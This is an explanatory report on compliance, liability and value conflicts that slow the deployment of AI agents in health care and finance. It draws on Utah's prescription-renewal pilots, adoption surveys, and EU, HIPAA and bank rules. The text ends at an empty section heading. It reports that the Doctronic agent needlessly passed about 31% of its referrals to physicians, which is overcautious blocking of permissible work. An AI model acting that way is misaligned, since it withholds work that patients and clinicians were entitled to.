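# Barriers to deploying AI agents in sensitive domains: compliance, liability and differing human values

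## What AI agents are and what their deployment requires

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans steps and takes actions through software tools, with limited human direction. Agents can book travel, change records in a database, move money or send a prescription to a pharmacy. Organisations often hesitate to let an agent do such things alone in sensitive domains, which are fields such as health care, finance and government where errors can seriously harm people's health, money, rights or safety. Some of their reasons are technical, but many are not. The law may reserve the task for a licensed person, nobody may know who would pay for a mistake, or the people the agent serves may object to how it treats them. Besides a capable model, an organisation that wants to deploy an agent therefore needs ways to limit, check and record the agent's actions, and the agreement of regulators,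 insurers, professional bodies and its own staff.

### How an agent works

*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding unapproved agents on company computers, distinguishes agents, which act, from chatbots, which answer. An agent can act because its model runs in a loop. The model receives a goal and a description of the current situation, then produces a next step. Ordinary software turns that step into a call to a tool, such as a database query or a payment system. The tool's result goes back to the model as new input, and the model produces another step. This repeats until the agent finishes the task or something stops it. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) illustrates the difference with travel planning. A generative AI system can draft an itinerary, while an agent can also make the bookings and check that they do not clash with the traveller's other plans.

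A more consequential example is the agent for renewing prescriptions that the company Doctronic launched in Utah in January 2026. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes the workflow. An outside service confirms the patient's identity. The patient photographs a pill bottle or an old label, and the agent reads the name, drug and dose from the picture. It then checks Surescripts, a prescription database, for anything more recent. If the database returns a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a physician. Otherwise the agent asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests, and compares the answers with clinical guidelines. It then approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician.

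A chatbot can also misread a label, but it only produces text, which a person must believe and act on before anyone is harmed. When an agent misreads the label and nothing intervenes, a pharmacy receives a prescription for the wrong dose.

Errors can also carry through the loop, since each step starts from the result of the one before. Suppose a task takes ten steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time. If slips are independent and nothing later catches them, all ten steps come out right only about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904). Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, the record of a workshop of thirty experts, add that such errors are hard to trace, because a biased search result or a leading prompt can shape many later actions without any single component being plainly at fault. The loop can also catch errors. The Surescripts query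 exists partly to catch an outdated label, and *AI Agent Systems* (2026) counts verifying outcomes among the things an agent's loop can do. A well-designed agent should therefore do better than the ten-step figure, which assumes no checking.

Writers disagree about what a system needs to count as an agent. According to *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026), some apply the word to any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, while others require tools, planning or some control over the order of steps. Haque, Ridoy and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Agentic AI*, reserve "agentic AI" for groups of agents that coordinate with each other. For a hospital or a bank, access to tools seems to matter most, since a system that can send a prescription raises much the same legal and moral questions whether one model runs it or several.

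Autonomy, or how far an agent proceeds without a person directing or approving its steps, is a separate matter and largely a deployment choice. Under the Utah agreement, for the first 250 patients, physicians review renewals before they reach the pharmacy. They review renewals for the next 1,000 patients afterwards, and then a monthly sample of 5% to 10%. The agent's autonomy could rise at each stage without any change to the agent itself. Seven months into the pilot, doctors were still reviewing every case, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

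### Who is involved

Deploying an AI agent involves four parties. The provider is the company that supplies the model or the agent product. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent into use. The user gives the agent instructions or requests. An affected person is anyone the agent's actions have consequences for, whether or not they use it. If a bank buys an agent to manage overdue loans, the software company is the provider, the bank is the deployer, the employee who assigns the accounts is the user, and the borrowers are affected people, who may not know the agent exists.

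The roles can overlap. Doctronic both supplies and operates its agent, and a patient who requests a renewal is both a user and an affected person. One role can also be split among several companies. Jenkins and colleagues point out that a single deployed agent may combine a base model, a framework that manages its steps, add-on tools, a search system and subordinate agents, all from different suppliers. If the agent does something wrong, the cause may lie with one company while another holds the records needed to find it. Legal duties usually attach to particular roles, and the experts complain more that these duties fit such an arrangement poorly than that duties are missing.

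### Three separate barriers

Compliance means meeting the applicable laws, regulations and internal policies, and being able to show it. Liability is legal responsibility to pay for harm. Value mismatch is a conflict between how an agent acts and what a user, deployer, provider, profession or affected person considers right. Making an agent more reliable helps with all three, but they are separate barriers, and removing one can leave the others in place, as the Utah pilots show.

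Compliance was the first barrier to deploying Doctronic's agent. State and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed medical professionals, as ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) explained, so the agent lacked permission to renew prescriptions, however well it performed. Utah's professional licensing division allowed it to do so by agreeing not to enforce certain licensing rules for twelve months, provided that Doctronic kept to the agreed procedures and drugs. The agreement did not settle compliance entirely. The federal Food and Drug Administration oversees AI that directly affects medical decisions, and some experts believe this includes Doctronic's agent. The company's executives would not tell the reporter whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

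The state's permission did not prevent a conflict of values over the agent. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) strongly recommended that the state suspend the programme immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It also objected to the idea itself, because it believed every refill requires a fresh clinical judgment about doses, side effects and interactions, and patients who keep refilling without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a licensed physician was reviewing every refill in the first phase and that the pilot was a controlled test.

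That reply addresses the immediate safety concern but not the underlying disagreement. Doctronic's proposal treats routine renewal as repetitive administrative work, and says that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any clinical contact with the patient. The board regards the same task as medicine. Evidence, such as data on how much physicians reassess patients when approving refills, could reduce the disagreement. It might not resolve it, because part of the question is who should make such decisions. Values can also conflict without a profession objecting. Jenkins and colleagues describe a financial agent, built to maximise efficiency, that treats wealthy and vulnerable customers differently because its criteria favour profit. Customers may reasonably think this unfair even if nobody intended to discriminate.

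The Utah agreement waives no legal remedy for an injured patient. The Utah Department of Commerce describes the same arrangement in its agreement with Legion, a company whose agent renews psychiatric prescriptions. The state relaxes licensing enforcement, but anyone harmed can still sue. Normally the doctor who signs a prescription is responsible for the consequences. Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that it is unclear whether the company behind the AI would carry the same responsibility. Courts have not decided, mostly because nobody has yet brought such a case.

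Doctronic says that it has a malpractice policy for its AI, the first of its kind, so its agent is apparently insurable. Slides from the State of Utah also list clearer liability terms among the improvements to the pilot. Insurers might refuse to cover losses from another agent, and a hospital could then sensibly decide not to deploy it, even if regulators permitted it and clinicians and patients wanted it.

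### The kinds of oversight tool

An oversight tool is a technical means of limiting, checking, testing or recording what an agent does. The main kinds are these:

- Permission limits fix in advance which data, tools and actions an agent can reach, for example by confining it to a list of approved drugs.
- Approval gates hold a proposed action until a person accepts it.
- Pre-action checks are software that allows, blocks, changes or queries a proposed action before it runs.
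- Policy tests put the agent through prepared cases and count how often it breaks the deployer's rules.
- Monitoring systems watch the agent in use and raise an alarm when something looks wrong; Doctronic's proposal includes a language model that reviews every patient interaction.
- Delegated credentials are verifiable digital proofs that a person gave an agent permission for stated actions within stated limits.
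- Audit logs are protected records of what an agent did, on whose authority and with what data.

These tools address the three barriers unevenly. A pre-action check can stop an agent from renewing a drug that is not on the list, but it cannot add the drug to the list or decide whether software should renew drugs at all. Jenkins and colleagues similarly argue that logs and explanations support compliance only when someone has the duty and the power to act on them. Otherwise, an audit log of an unlawful prescription only provides evidence of the violation. In *Socio-technical aspects of Agentic AI*, Donta, Saleh and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that system design alone cannot fully address concerns about accountability, trust and value alignment.

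### An invented example: prescription renewals at a hospital group

Deployers rarely publish enough figures to follow one agent from start to finish and work out how much a given tool helps, so the following case and its figures are invented. A hospital group buys an agent from a software company to handle prescription renewals. The agent receives 1,000 requests a day. It may renew the prescription, refuse the request or pass it to a clinician.

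Assume that 1% of the agent's first proposals would break a rule, which makes 10 a day, or 3,650 a year. A first proposal is what the agent would do if no check or person intervened. A rule is any applicable law or hospital policy, such as a requirement for a recent blood test before renewing a certain drug. The software company is the provider, the hospital group is the deployer, and clinicians and patients are the users. The affected people include patients whose pharmacies file requests for them and who never deal with the agent.

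In October 2026, Utah approved three more health AI pilots that could eventually supply care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on to the state's experiment (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

The assumed 1% is harder to compare with experience. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reported that, during the first five months of the Doctronic pilot, the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information on the rest. They thought the agent had been too cautious in 31% of the cases it passed to them. At the invented hospital's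 volume, those rates would mean 720 recommended renewals a day, with reviewers wanting more information on about 65, and 280 cases passed on, about 87 of them needlessly. The needless referrals resemble false alarms, which are acceptable actions that a check or a reviewer wrongly stops, except that here the agent stopped itself.

These figures don't measure how often the agent breaks rules. A second physician who reviewed the disputed renewals usually disagreed with the first one's request for more information, and at least one of the two found approval appropriate in 97% of the recommended renewals. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. For Legion's agent, Utah requires more than 98% agreement with physicians over the first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000. An agent that barely met the 99% standard would produce nearly 10 disagreements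 a day at the invented hospital, so the assumed figure is in a plausible range, although a physician may disagree with a proposal that breaks no rule.

A person or a piece of software has to search through 1,000 proposals, most of them fine, to find the 10 that break rules. The other 990 may still include a refusal that follows every policy but that the patient's own doctor would consider wrong.

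## What holds agent projects back, and how to find out

In Utah, a licensing rule kept an agent away from patients until the state agreed not to enforce the rule. This one case doesn't show that compliance, liability and conflicting values hold back most agent projects. People who build agents mostly complain that the agents don't work consistently enough, while managers tend to name security and compliance staff as the obstacle. Both groups could be right, because the surveys differ in their questions and respondents, and some leave out abandoned projects.

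### What the builders of working agents report

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) collected probably the most detailed evidence on agents in real use. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed the teams behind 20 agents, all in production or a final pilot, and surveyed 306 people who build agents. One of the 20 automates insurance claims by looking up coverage, reviewing whether a treatment is medically necessary and identifying risks, always in that order. The study found that 68% of agents run at most 10 steps before a person intervenes, 74% depend mainly on human evaluation, and reliability, meaning consistently correct behaviour over time, is the top challenge.

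These percentages describe only some of the 306 respondents. The main results use only the 86 responses about systems in production or pilot use, and fewer people answered each question because every question was optional.

| Finding | Share | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| At most 10 steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 survey respondents with deployed systems |
| People check the agent's outputs | 74% | 31 survey respondents with deployed systems |
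| Core technical performance is the top challenge | 38% | 29 survey respondents with deployed systems |
| Compliance and user trust is the top challenge | 17% | the same 29 |
| Transparency and governance is the top challenge | 3% | the same 29 |
| Off-the-shelf model with no further training | 70% | the 20 interviewed teams |

An appendix covers systems at every stage, including prototypes, but even there only 89 people answered the question about steps. The 2026 conference version of *Measuring Agents in Production* more fairly gives the survey's size as 86 deployed systems.

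Respondents could name several evaluation methods, so the 74% figure means that people check the outputs of 74% of the systems, not necessarily that they do most of the checking. Some 52% used an AI model as a judge, and 42% used fixed rules.

Compliance and user trust came fourth of five categories of challenge. Eleven of the 29 respondents put core technical performance first, five put compliance first and one put transparency and governance first. The order is uncertain because there were so few answers. Even if the 29 were a random sample, the 95% interval would be about 23% to 56% for technical performance and about 8% to 35% for compliance. The categories are also broad. Core technical performance includes speed and computing resources as well as reliability. Transparency and governance includes both liability and fairness, so the study offers almost no separate information about liability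 or values.

A bigger difficulty is that all of these systems had already reached users, so the questionnaire missed any agent rejected at the proposal stage, for example by a hospital's lawyers. Pan and colleagues also recruited largely through professional networks and events for agent builders. Just over half of the deployed agents served the organisation's own employees, where errors usually do less harm and a supervisor is close by. The researchers cite these settings as a reason why security and compliance ranked low. Their ranking shows what is hard once an organisation has allowed an agent to run, but it is weak evidence of why other organisations never allow one.

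### What managers and regulated firms report

Managers report nearly the opposite. Caylent, which sells AI and cloud services, had a polling firm survey 200 senior leaders in the United States and Canada. According to Campus Technology's *Agentic AI Moves from Pilot Phase to Production*, 54.5% of them identified security as a blocker, 48% named compliance and risk, 34.5% named legal and procurement, and only 16% named engineers.

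These answers identify the teams that blocked agents, but not their reasons. A security team may refuse an agent because it makes too many mistakes. Caylent would count that refusal under security, while an engineer answering Pan and colleagues would probably call it a reliability problem. Despite the blockers, 59.5% of the same leaders said they already ran agents autonomously in production. All 200 were exploring agents for software engineering or cloud operations, so the results may not apply to agents used in patient care or lending.

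Merzlova (2026), in *Compliance and Audit Barriers to AI Adoption in Regulated Industries*, asked what had happened to particular projects. The study, from the software company SumatoSoft, draws on written accounts from 33 firms in health care, finance and related fields such as law and payroll. Twenty-two had redesigned an AI system to satisfy a rule, five had delivered one late, and two had abandoned one. Three had met no obstacle, and one respondent advised other firms but did not run a system itself.

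Another of the study's headline figures is less convincing. Merzlova classes 19 of the 33 main obstacles as problems of producing evidence rather than problems with the model. Twelve firms could not reconstruct how a system had reached a decision, and four could not document where their data came from or whether people had consented to its use. Those add up to only 16. Because 19 is odd and every other category contains an even number of firms, the total must include the seven firms whose obstacle was confidential data. Limits on what data a system may see are a compliance matter, but they mostly concern access, and better records would not remove them.

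Problems of evidence and accuracy can also be hard to separate. CoinLedger, a tax software company, built a model to match cryptocurrency transactions to taxable events. It was right 99.2% of the time, but each error could give a customer the wrong tax bill. Auditors objected that the output lacked supporting documentation. The company then ran a conventional rules engine alongside the model and kept a permanent record of every result, which took four months and cost about $140,000. The errors were clearly part of the problem, although Merzlova treats these changes as work on evidence.

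The 33 accounts cannot establish how common any of this is. Merzlova found respondents partly through a platform that rewards them with publicity, asked them which requirement had slowed or blocked a project, and coded every answer without a second reader. SumatoSoft also sells the kind of compliance work the study recommends. Merzlova acknowledges that firms with a compliance story had more reason to reply, which inflates the number of obstacles reported. Abandoned projects may be underreported, since executives looking for publicity have little reason to describe a failure.

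### What official statistics add

Government surveys are much larger and are run by bodies with no product to promote, but most cover AI in general. The ONS, the UK's statistics office, found that 35% of firms with ten or more employees used some form of AI in June 2026. When asked what had prevented or delayed adoption, 41% reported no barriers. Among the rest, lack of expertise was one of the most common barriers, and firms cited regulation less often than lack of expertise or cost.

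*AI Adoption Research*, a report by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology updated in February 2026, surveyed 3,500 businesses in early 2025, when agents were much less common than they are now. Only 7% of the businesses using AI used agents. Among those using or planning to use agents, 32% reported significant barriers, compared with 18% for text tools.

DSIT's list of reasons for not adopting AI covers AI as a whole. Some 71% of businesses had not identified a use for it, 60% lacked skills, 28% found regulation unclear and 22% had ethical concerns. Ethical concerns seem to matter a lot to the minority of firms that have them, since 80% of those firms called them a significant barrier, the highest figure for any reason. That is about 18% of all businesses (0.22 × 0.80). By comparison, 62% of businesses that had not identified a use for AI called this a significant barrier,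 or about 44% of all businesses (0.71 × 0.62).

Neither UK survey covers sensitive domains well. The ONS survey excludes finance and insurance, public administration and public health care, and DSIT's sample excludes health care and public administration.

American figures suggest that regulation does not simply keep AI out of finance. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 33.9% of finance and insurance businesses used AI in early May 2026, compared with 19.8% of all businesses. Finance might have adopted even more AI under lighter rules, and much of what it adopted may be harmless, since a bank can count as an AI user without letting software move any money. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 57% of American firms using AI confined it to three business functions or fewer,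 and that writing and editing was the most common use of generative AI by workers.

### Why the figures disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from definitions. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether businesses used AI in producing goods or services. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* points out that measured adoption nearly doubled to 18% when the Bureau began asking about use in any business function. By a stricter test, only 11% of S&P 500 companies had integrated AI deeply into their business processes, according to a table in *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026).

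The term "agent" is used even more loosely. Camunda, which sells software for coordinating agents, surveyed 1,150 senior IT leaders, and 71% said their organisations used AI agents. But 80% of the deployed agents were basic chatbots or assistants, many of which would not count as agents under the definition used here. Camunda also found that only 11% of agent use cases had reached production in the past year. Both figures can be true because the 71% counts organisations and the 11% counts projects, so a company with one agent in production and nine unfinished projects still counts as using agents.

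How important legal uncertainty appears can also depend on which companies are counted. Markeviciute (2026), in *Why European businesses are not using AI tools*, reported that 7.5% of medium-sized EU companies cited unclear legal consequences as a reason for not using AI. BCCI's *Why companies that considered AI decided against it* gives 53.6%. Both figures come from Eurostat's data for 2025, but Markeviciute's is apparently a share of all medium-sized companies, most of which either already use AI or never considered it, while BCCI's covers only firms with ten or more people that had considered AI. BCCI's figure is more useful for explaining why interested firms hold back. Even among those firms, the most common reason was a lack of expertise, at 70.3%.

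Sample size and sponsorship also affect how reliable these figures are. About 117,000 businesses answered the Census Bureau's AI supplement, though that was only about 10% of those it approached. Caylent's sample of 200 leaders and Merzlova's of 33 firms give far less precise estimates, and the sponsors sell remedies for the problems they report. The answers may still be true, but sponsors also choose the questions and decide which results to advertise.

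### Measuring a rule's effect directly

All of these surveys rely on the reasons respondents give. A manager may blame regulation because it sounds better than admitting the project had no budget, or may blame cost when the cost comes from a legal review. It would be better to observe what firms do when a rule changes.

*Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) applies this approach to American election candidates. It compares the change in candidates' use of AI-generated content after their state's law took effect with the change in other states over the same period. The model treats a candidate's AI use as the sum of a state effect, a year effect, β if the law is in force, and random variation. The state effect accounts for lasting differences between states, the year effect accounts for changes that affect every state at once, and β is the estimated effect of the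 law.

The same method would work for agents. Suppose some states relax their licensing rules, and the share of hospitals there using renewal agents rises from 4% to 15%, while in other states it rises from 5% to 9%. The estimated effect of relaxing the rules is 7 percentage points (11 − 4). The estimate is right only if the share would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups. That may well be false, because states probably relax their rules where companies are already asking to launch, as Doctronic did in Utah.

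Nobody seems to have published such a study of agents in medicine or finance. The rule clearly mattered in Utah, although doctors kept reviewing renewals after the state relaxed it. A change in American bank supervision suggests the opposite. New guidance on managing banks' models excluded generative AI and agents, but Merzlova saw no relief among the financial technology firms in the sample. Eight of the 33 respondents named their customers' security reviews as the constraint that held them up, and customers can keep demanding evidence whatever a regulator does. However, the guidance changed around the time Merzlova was collecting answers, so any effect had little time to appear.

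### Rival explanations

Reliability is the best supported of the rival explanations, at least for agents that organisations have already built. It comes first in Pan and colleagues' ranking and also appears in studies designed to investigate something else. One of Merzlova's respondents, a medical consultant, suspended a pilot for drafting clinical notes after staff found errors, and about a third of the notes needed a physician's correction.

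Data and integration problems are probably nearly as common. Of the 29 people who ranked challenges for Pan and colleagues, 17 put technical performance, compliance or governance first. That leaves 12 who put data quality or connecting the agent to existing systems first. In the European figures Markeviciute reported, missing data and incompatible systems were each a problem for about 6% to 7% of companies, slightly fewer than legal uncertainty was.

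Weak returns may explain more than either of these. In DSIT's survey, 77% of businesses using AI had seen no change in revenue, although 56% thought their employees had become more productive. Forrester's *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* (2026) gives uncertain returns as the main reason companies stay in pilots. It also cites the cost of logging every autonomous action and defending it to an auditor, which suggests that poor returns and compliance are not really separate explanations.

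Suppose that clinicians at the invented hospital spend 3 minutes on each of the 1,000 daily renewal requests, or 50 hours a day. If the agent handled every request alone, the hospital would save all 50 hours. If policy requires a clinician to approve each proposal, and approval takes 2 minutes, clinicians still spend about 33 hours and the hospital saves only 17. If the agent costs more than those 17 hours are worth, the finance department will cancel it for poor returns, even though the review requirement removed most of the savings. The hospital might relax the requirement if the agent became more reliable.

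A single mistake can also belong to several categories. Softjourn, a software company in Merzlova's sample, tried an AI tool on the sign-up process for payment cards. The tool reclassified a mandatory compliance step as optional, and nobody noticed until a person reviewed the work. An engineer would reasonably call this unreliability, while a lawyer would call it a compliance failure.

### The complaint that adoption is too fast

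Hover (2026), in *Agentic AI adoption outpaces governance in regulated industries*, argues that agents are already in use in finance departments whose governance has not caught up. In a Deloitte survey of 3,235 business and technology leaders in 24 countries, only 21% said their organisations had a mature system for governing agents, yet 74% expected their companies to be using agents at least moderately by 2027.

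If weak governance reliably stopped agent projects, these leaders should expect slower growth, unless they expect to fix their governance quickly. Deloitte sells advice on the subject, and the respondents judged for themselves whether their governance was "mature". Some of the reported adoption may also be less substantial than it sounds. In *An agentic bank?*, Alexander and Xiao (2026) advise scepticism about adoption claims because the term "agentic" has no clear definition and nobody has a good way to measure the returns.

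Agents can spread too fast in small uses, which may get little scrutiny, and too slowly in large ones, which may face long delays. A missing approval process only holds up a project if somebody has the power to insist on one. An employee who connects an agent to a spreadsheet may never ask for permission, while a team that wants an agent to approve loans has to. According to the ONS, 55% of British employees used AI for work or education in mid-2026, compared with 35% of firms that reported using it, so much of this use probably happens without a formal decision by the employer.

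### Whether the barriers stop projects or change them

Compliance barriers seem mostly to change projects already under way rather than end them. Among the firms Merzlova studied, redesigns and delays outnumbered abandoned projects 27 to 2. The redesigned systems usually had less autonomy, a named person who approved decisions, and record-keeping built in from the start. One tax compliance firm had planned for AI to resolve mismatched vendor records automatically, but ended up with fixed rules and human review.

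Pan and colleagues found similar restrictions on agents, but the teams they interviewed mainly wanted reliability. Sixteen of the 20 teams fixed the agent's sequence of tasks in advance, some gave it read-only access, and deployed agents generally ran fewer steps on their own than prototypes did. An agent may stop for approval after five steps because an engineer distrusted it or because a regulator required the stop, so you can't tell from its design alone which barrier was responsible.

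There is much less evidence about projects that never began. MedicalCert, a British company that issues medical certificates, told Merzlova that none of its AI projects had been blocked, because it decided from the start that only doctors would approve certificates. The study counts it among the three firms that met no obstacle. A lender in the sample similarly said that no regulator had formally blocked a project, but that riskier workflows struggled to get internal approval and became tools that assist a named employee. Legal and professional limits may have their largest effect at this early stage, but almost nobody counts the projects that are dropped or scaled back then.

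The case that liability and values slow adoption is weaker still, mainly for lack of measurement. An architecture practice interviewed for DSIT's research asked who would be liable if an AI tool made a mistake in a building's design. In Caylent's survey, 36% of leaders named accountability for bugs and security flaws as their top concern about AI-written code. Neither source connects these concerns to a cancelled project. The share of firms reporting ethical objections ranges from about 3% of larger European companies to 22% of British businesses, depending on the survey question.

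### Diagnosing a stalled project

An organisation cannot learn from these averages why its own project has stalled. It can find out by questioning the people involved and checking what they say:

1. **Write down the exact action in dispute.** "Renew a blood pressure prescription without a clinician seeing it" is specific enough for someone to approve or refuse. "Deploy the agent" is not.
2. **Find the person who is withholding approval, and ask what would change the decision.** The name of a department, or a word such as "risk", is not yet an answer.
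3. **Check the answer against a document or a measurement.** Someone who cites a rule should be able to produce its text, and someone who cites an insurer should be able to produce the exclusion. If the objection is errors, test the agent on past cases and count them.
4. **Suppose each problem away in turn.** Would approval follow if the hospital's agent made no rule-breaking proposals instead of 10 a day? If the regulator consented in writing? If the provider agreed to pay for any harm? If the answer is still no, try combinations. Someone who would refuse even with all three probably objects to software making the decision at all, and more testing is unlikely to help.
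5. **Price the version that people would approve.** Include the time of everyone who has to review it. If the narrower agent is still worth having, redesign the project around it; otherwise stop, and record which condition would have to change before anyone tries again.

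## Finding the rules that apply and showing they are met

When someone blocks an agent by citing "compliance", the project team needs to know which rule they mean and what would satisfy it. Agents mostly fall under laws on privacy, medicine, banking or product safety that lawmakers wrote for people or ordinary software, and several of these can apply at once. The deployer has to identify the laws that apply, turn each into a duty that somebody can carry out, and keep evidence that the duty was met.

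### From a proposed use to a list of duties

Most of the list follows from what the agent decides, whose data it handles, where the affected people are, and who regulates the sector. If the invented hospital group were in the United States and wanted its agent to renew prescriptions without a clinician, the agent would decide whether a patient keeps receiving a drug, so state laws on medical practice would apply. Utah made exceptions to its laws on professional licensing, scope of practice, professional conduct and telehealth prescribing, among others, to allow Doctronic's agent, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*. The hospital's agent would also read health records, so federal privacy law would apply, and it may count as a medical device because it would affect treatment.

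The list of rules changes with the facts. If the agent only drafts renewals for a doctor to approve, most of the licensing problem disappears. If the hospital is in France, EU law replaces most of the American rules, and the EU's AI Act would also cover an American supplier whose agent the hospital uses. If the agent starts offering payment plans to patients who can't afford their drugs, consumer credit law may apply as well.

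Under its agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic must still obey every law the agreement does not expressly waive and obtain any other permits itself. The agreement waives no privacy, cybersecurity or disclosure law. According to the Office's *Frequently Asked Questions* page, it can grant relief only by working with the agency that regulates the industry in question.

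### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists its use, such as deciding who receives public benefits or health services, or assessing whether someone is creditworthy. It can also be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that EU product safety law already requires an outside body to assess. Many medical devices are in this group.

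In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties. The main dates, which the European Parliament's *AI Act* sets out in a timeline, are now these:

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including the duty to tell people they are dealing with AI |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses in Annex III |
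| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The high-risk duties therefore do not yet apply in December 2026. A single European hospital could face both later dates. An agent that decides who qualifies for publicly funded home care would fall under the 2027 date. A renewal agent makes treatment decisions, so it is probably a medical device and would fall under the 2028 date.

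Once the duties apply, the provider of a high-risk system must do the following:

- **Manage risks.** The provider identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduces them, tests the result, and repeats this throughout the system's life.
- **Keep records.** It writes technical documentation before putting the system on the market, and builds the system to log events automatically.
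- **Allow human oversight.** The design must let a person understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it.
- **Achieve an appropriate level of accuracy.** The system must also withstand errors and attacks, and its instructions must state how accurate it is.

The deployer has fewer duties. It must follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Public bodies and some lenders and insurers must also assess the system's effect on people's rights before they start using it.

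The Act gives no figure for "appropriate" accuracy. Technical standards are meant to supply that detail, and a provider that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has officially recognised, is legally presumed to comply. But the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament, they had published one harmonised standard by October 2026, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. A company building a benefits agent today therefore cannot look up how accurate the agent has to be. It can comply without a standard, but it has to show for itself that its methods are good enough.

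Some guidance will arrive late. Providers must have a plan for monitoring their systems after sale, and the law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* that the European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for this plan, three months before the Annex III duties begin.

The European Union's July amendments also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which now excludes AI that serves only purposes such as convenience, efficiency or user assistance, even inside a regulated product. An agent that books maintenance visits for a scanner would not be high-risk merely because the scanner is. The exclusion doesn't apply to the renewal agent if that agent is itself the medical device.

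### Decisions made solely by software

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already applies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing someone a loan qualifies, and stopping someone's medicine very likely does. An organisation may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result. If the decision uses health data, the organisation needs explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest, with safeguards in either case.

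Adding a person who approves everything does not get around Article 22. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's automated score counts as an automated decision when a lender relies heavily on it. If the hospital's clinicians sign the agent's refusals without reading them, a court could well treat those refusals as solely automated.

A hospital can reduce the problem by letting the agent approve requests but not refuse them. Doctronic's agent does roughly this, either approving a renewal or passing the case to a physician. Patients have little reason to contest an approval, although a wrong one can also have serious effects.

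Britain loosened its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 but kept tight limits on decisions that use health data.

### American health rules

HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, covers hospitals, insurers and the companies that handle patient data for them. A hospital's software supplier must sign a contract accepting HIPAA duties before it receives patient records, and so must any subcontractor that receives them. People and systems should get only the data they need, except when data is disclosed to a clinician for treatment and in a few other cases. The hospital must also be able to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic health records.

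Whether the agent is a medical device depends partly on how much autonomy it has. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device. One condition of the exclusion is that the software makes recommendations to a health professional who can independently review the reasons for them. An agent that drafts renewals for a doctor might meet this condition, but one that renews alone cannot, since no professional receives the recommendation. Removing the doctor could therefore bring the agent under the Food and Drug Administration's device rules, even if its code doesn't change.

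### American bank rules

Banks have long had guidance on "model risk", the risk of losing money by relying on a flawed or misused quantitative model. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other federal agencies in April, describes how a bank should test a model before use, have independent experts challenge it, compare its results with real outcomes, and keep an inventory of its models. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

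The definition of a model also excludes software that follows fixed rules with no statistical or economic theory behind them. Suppose a bank's lending agent uses a language model to plan its steps, calls a conventional credit-scoring model, and passes its proposals through a rules engine. The guidance covers only the credit-scoring model, so the bank could validate that model thoroughly without ever testing whether the whole system approves the right loans.

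The guidance sets no enforceable standards, so a bank doesn't break a rule by departing from it. But the agencies can act against unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. The Federal Reserve also expects banks to use their ordinary governance to determine the controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover.

A later framework for bank examiners partly fills the gap. It was issued by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks. (The OCC now calls AI "Super Intelligence", following an executive order of October 2026.) The framework has sixteen components, including permitted use, human control, testing, vendors and audit. Its central idea is that controls should be stricter where the consequences of failure are more serious, whatever the technology. A simple agent that can start payments may therefore need stricter control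 than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts. Examiners are meant to apply the framework with judgment, so a bank can't treat it as a checklist that guarantees approval.

State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reported in September that the agencies' umbrella group had published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners to use. A state-supervised bank can at least prepare answers to those questions before an examiner arrives.

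### Guidance written for agents

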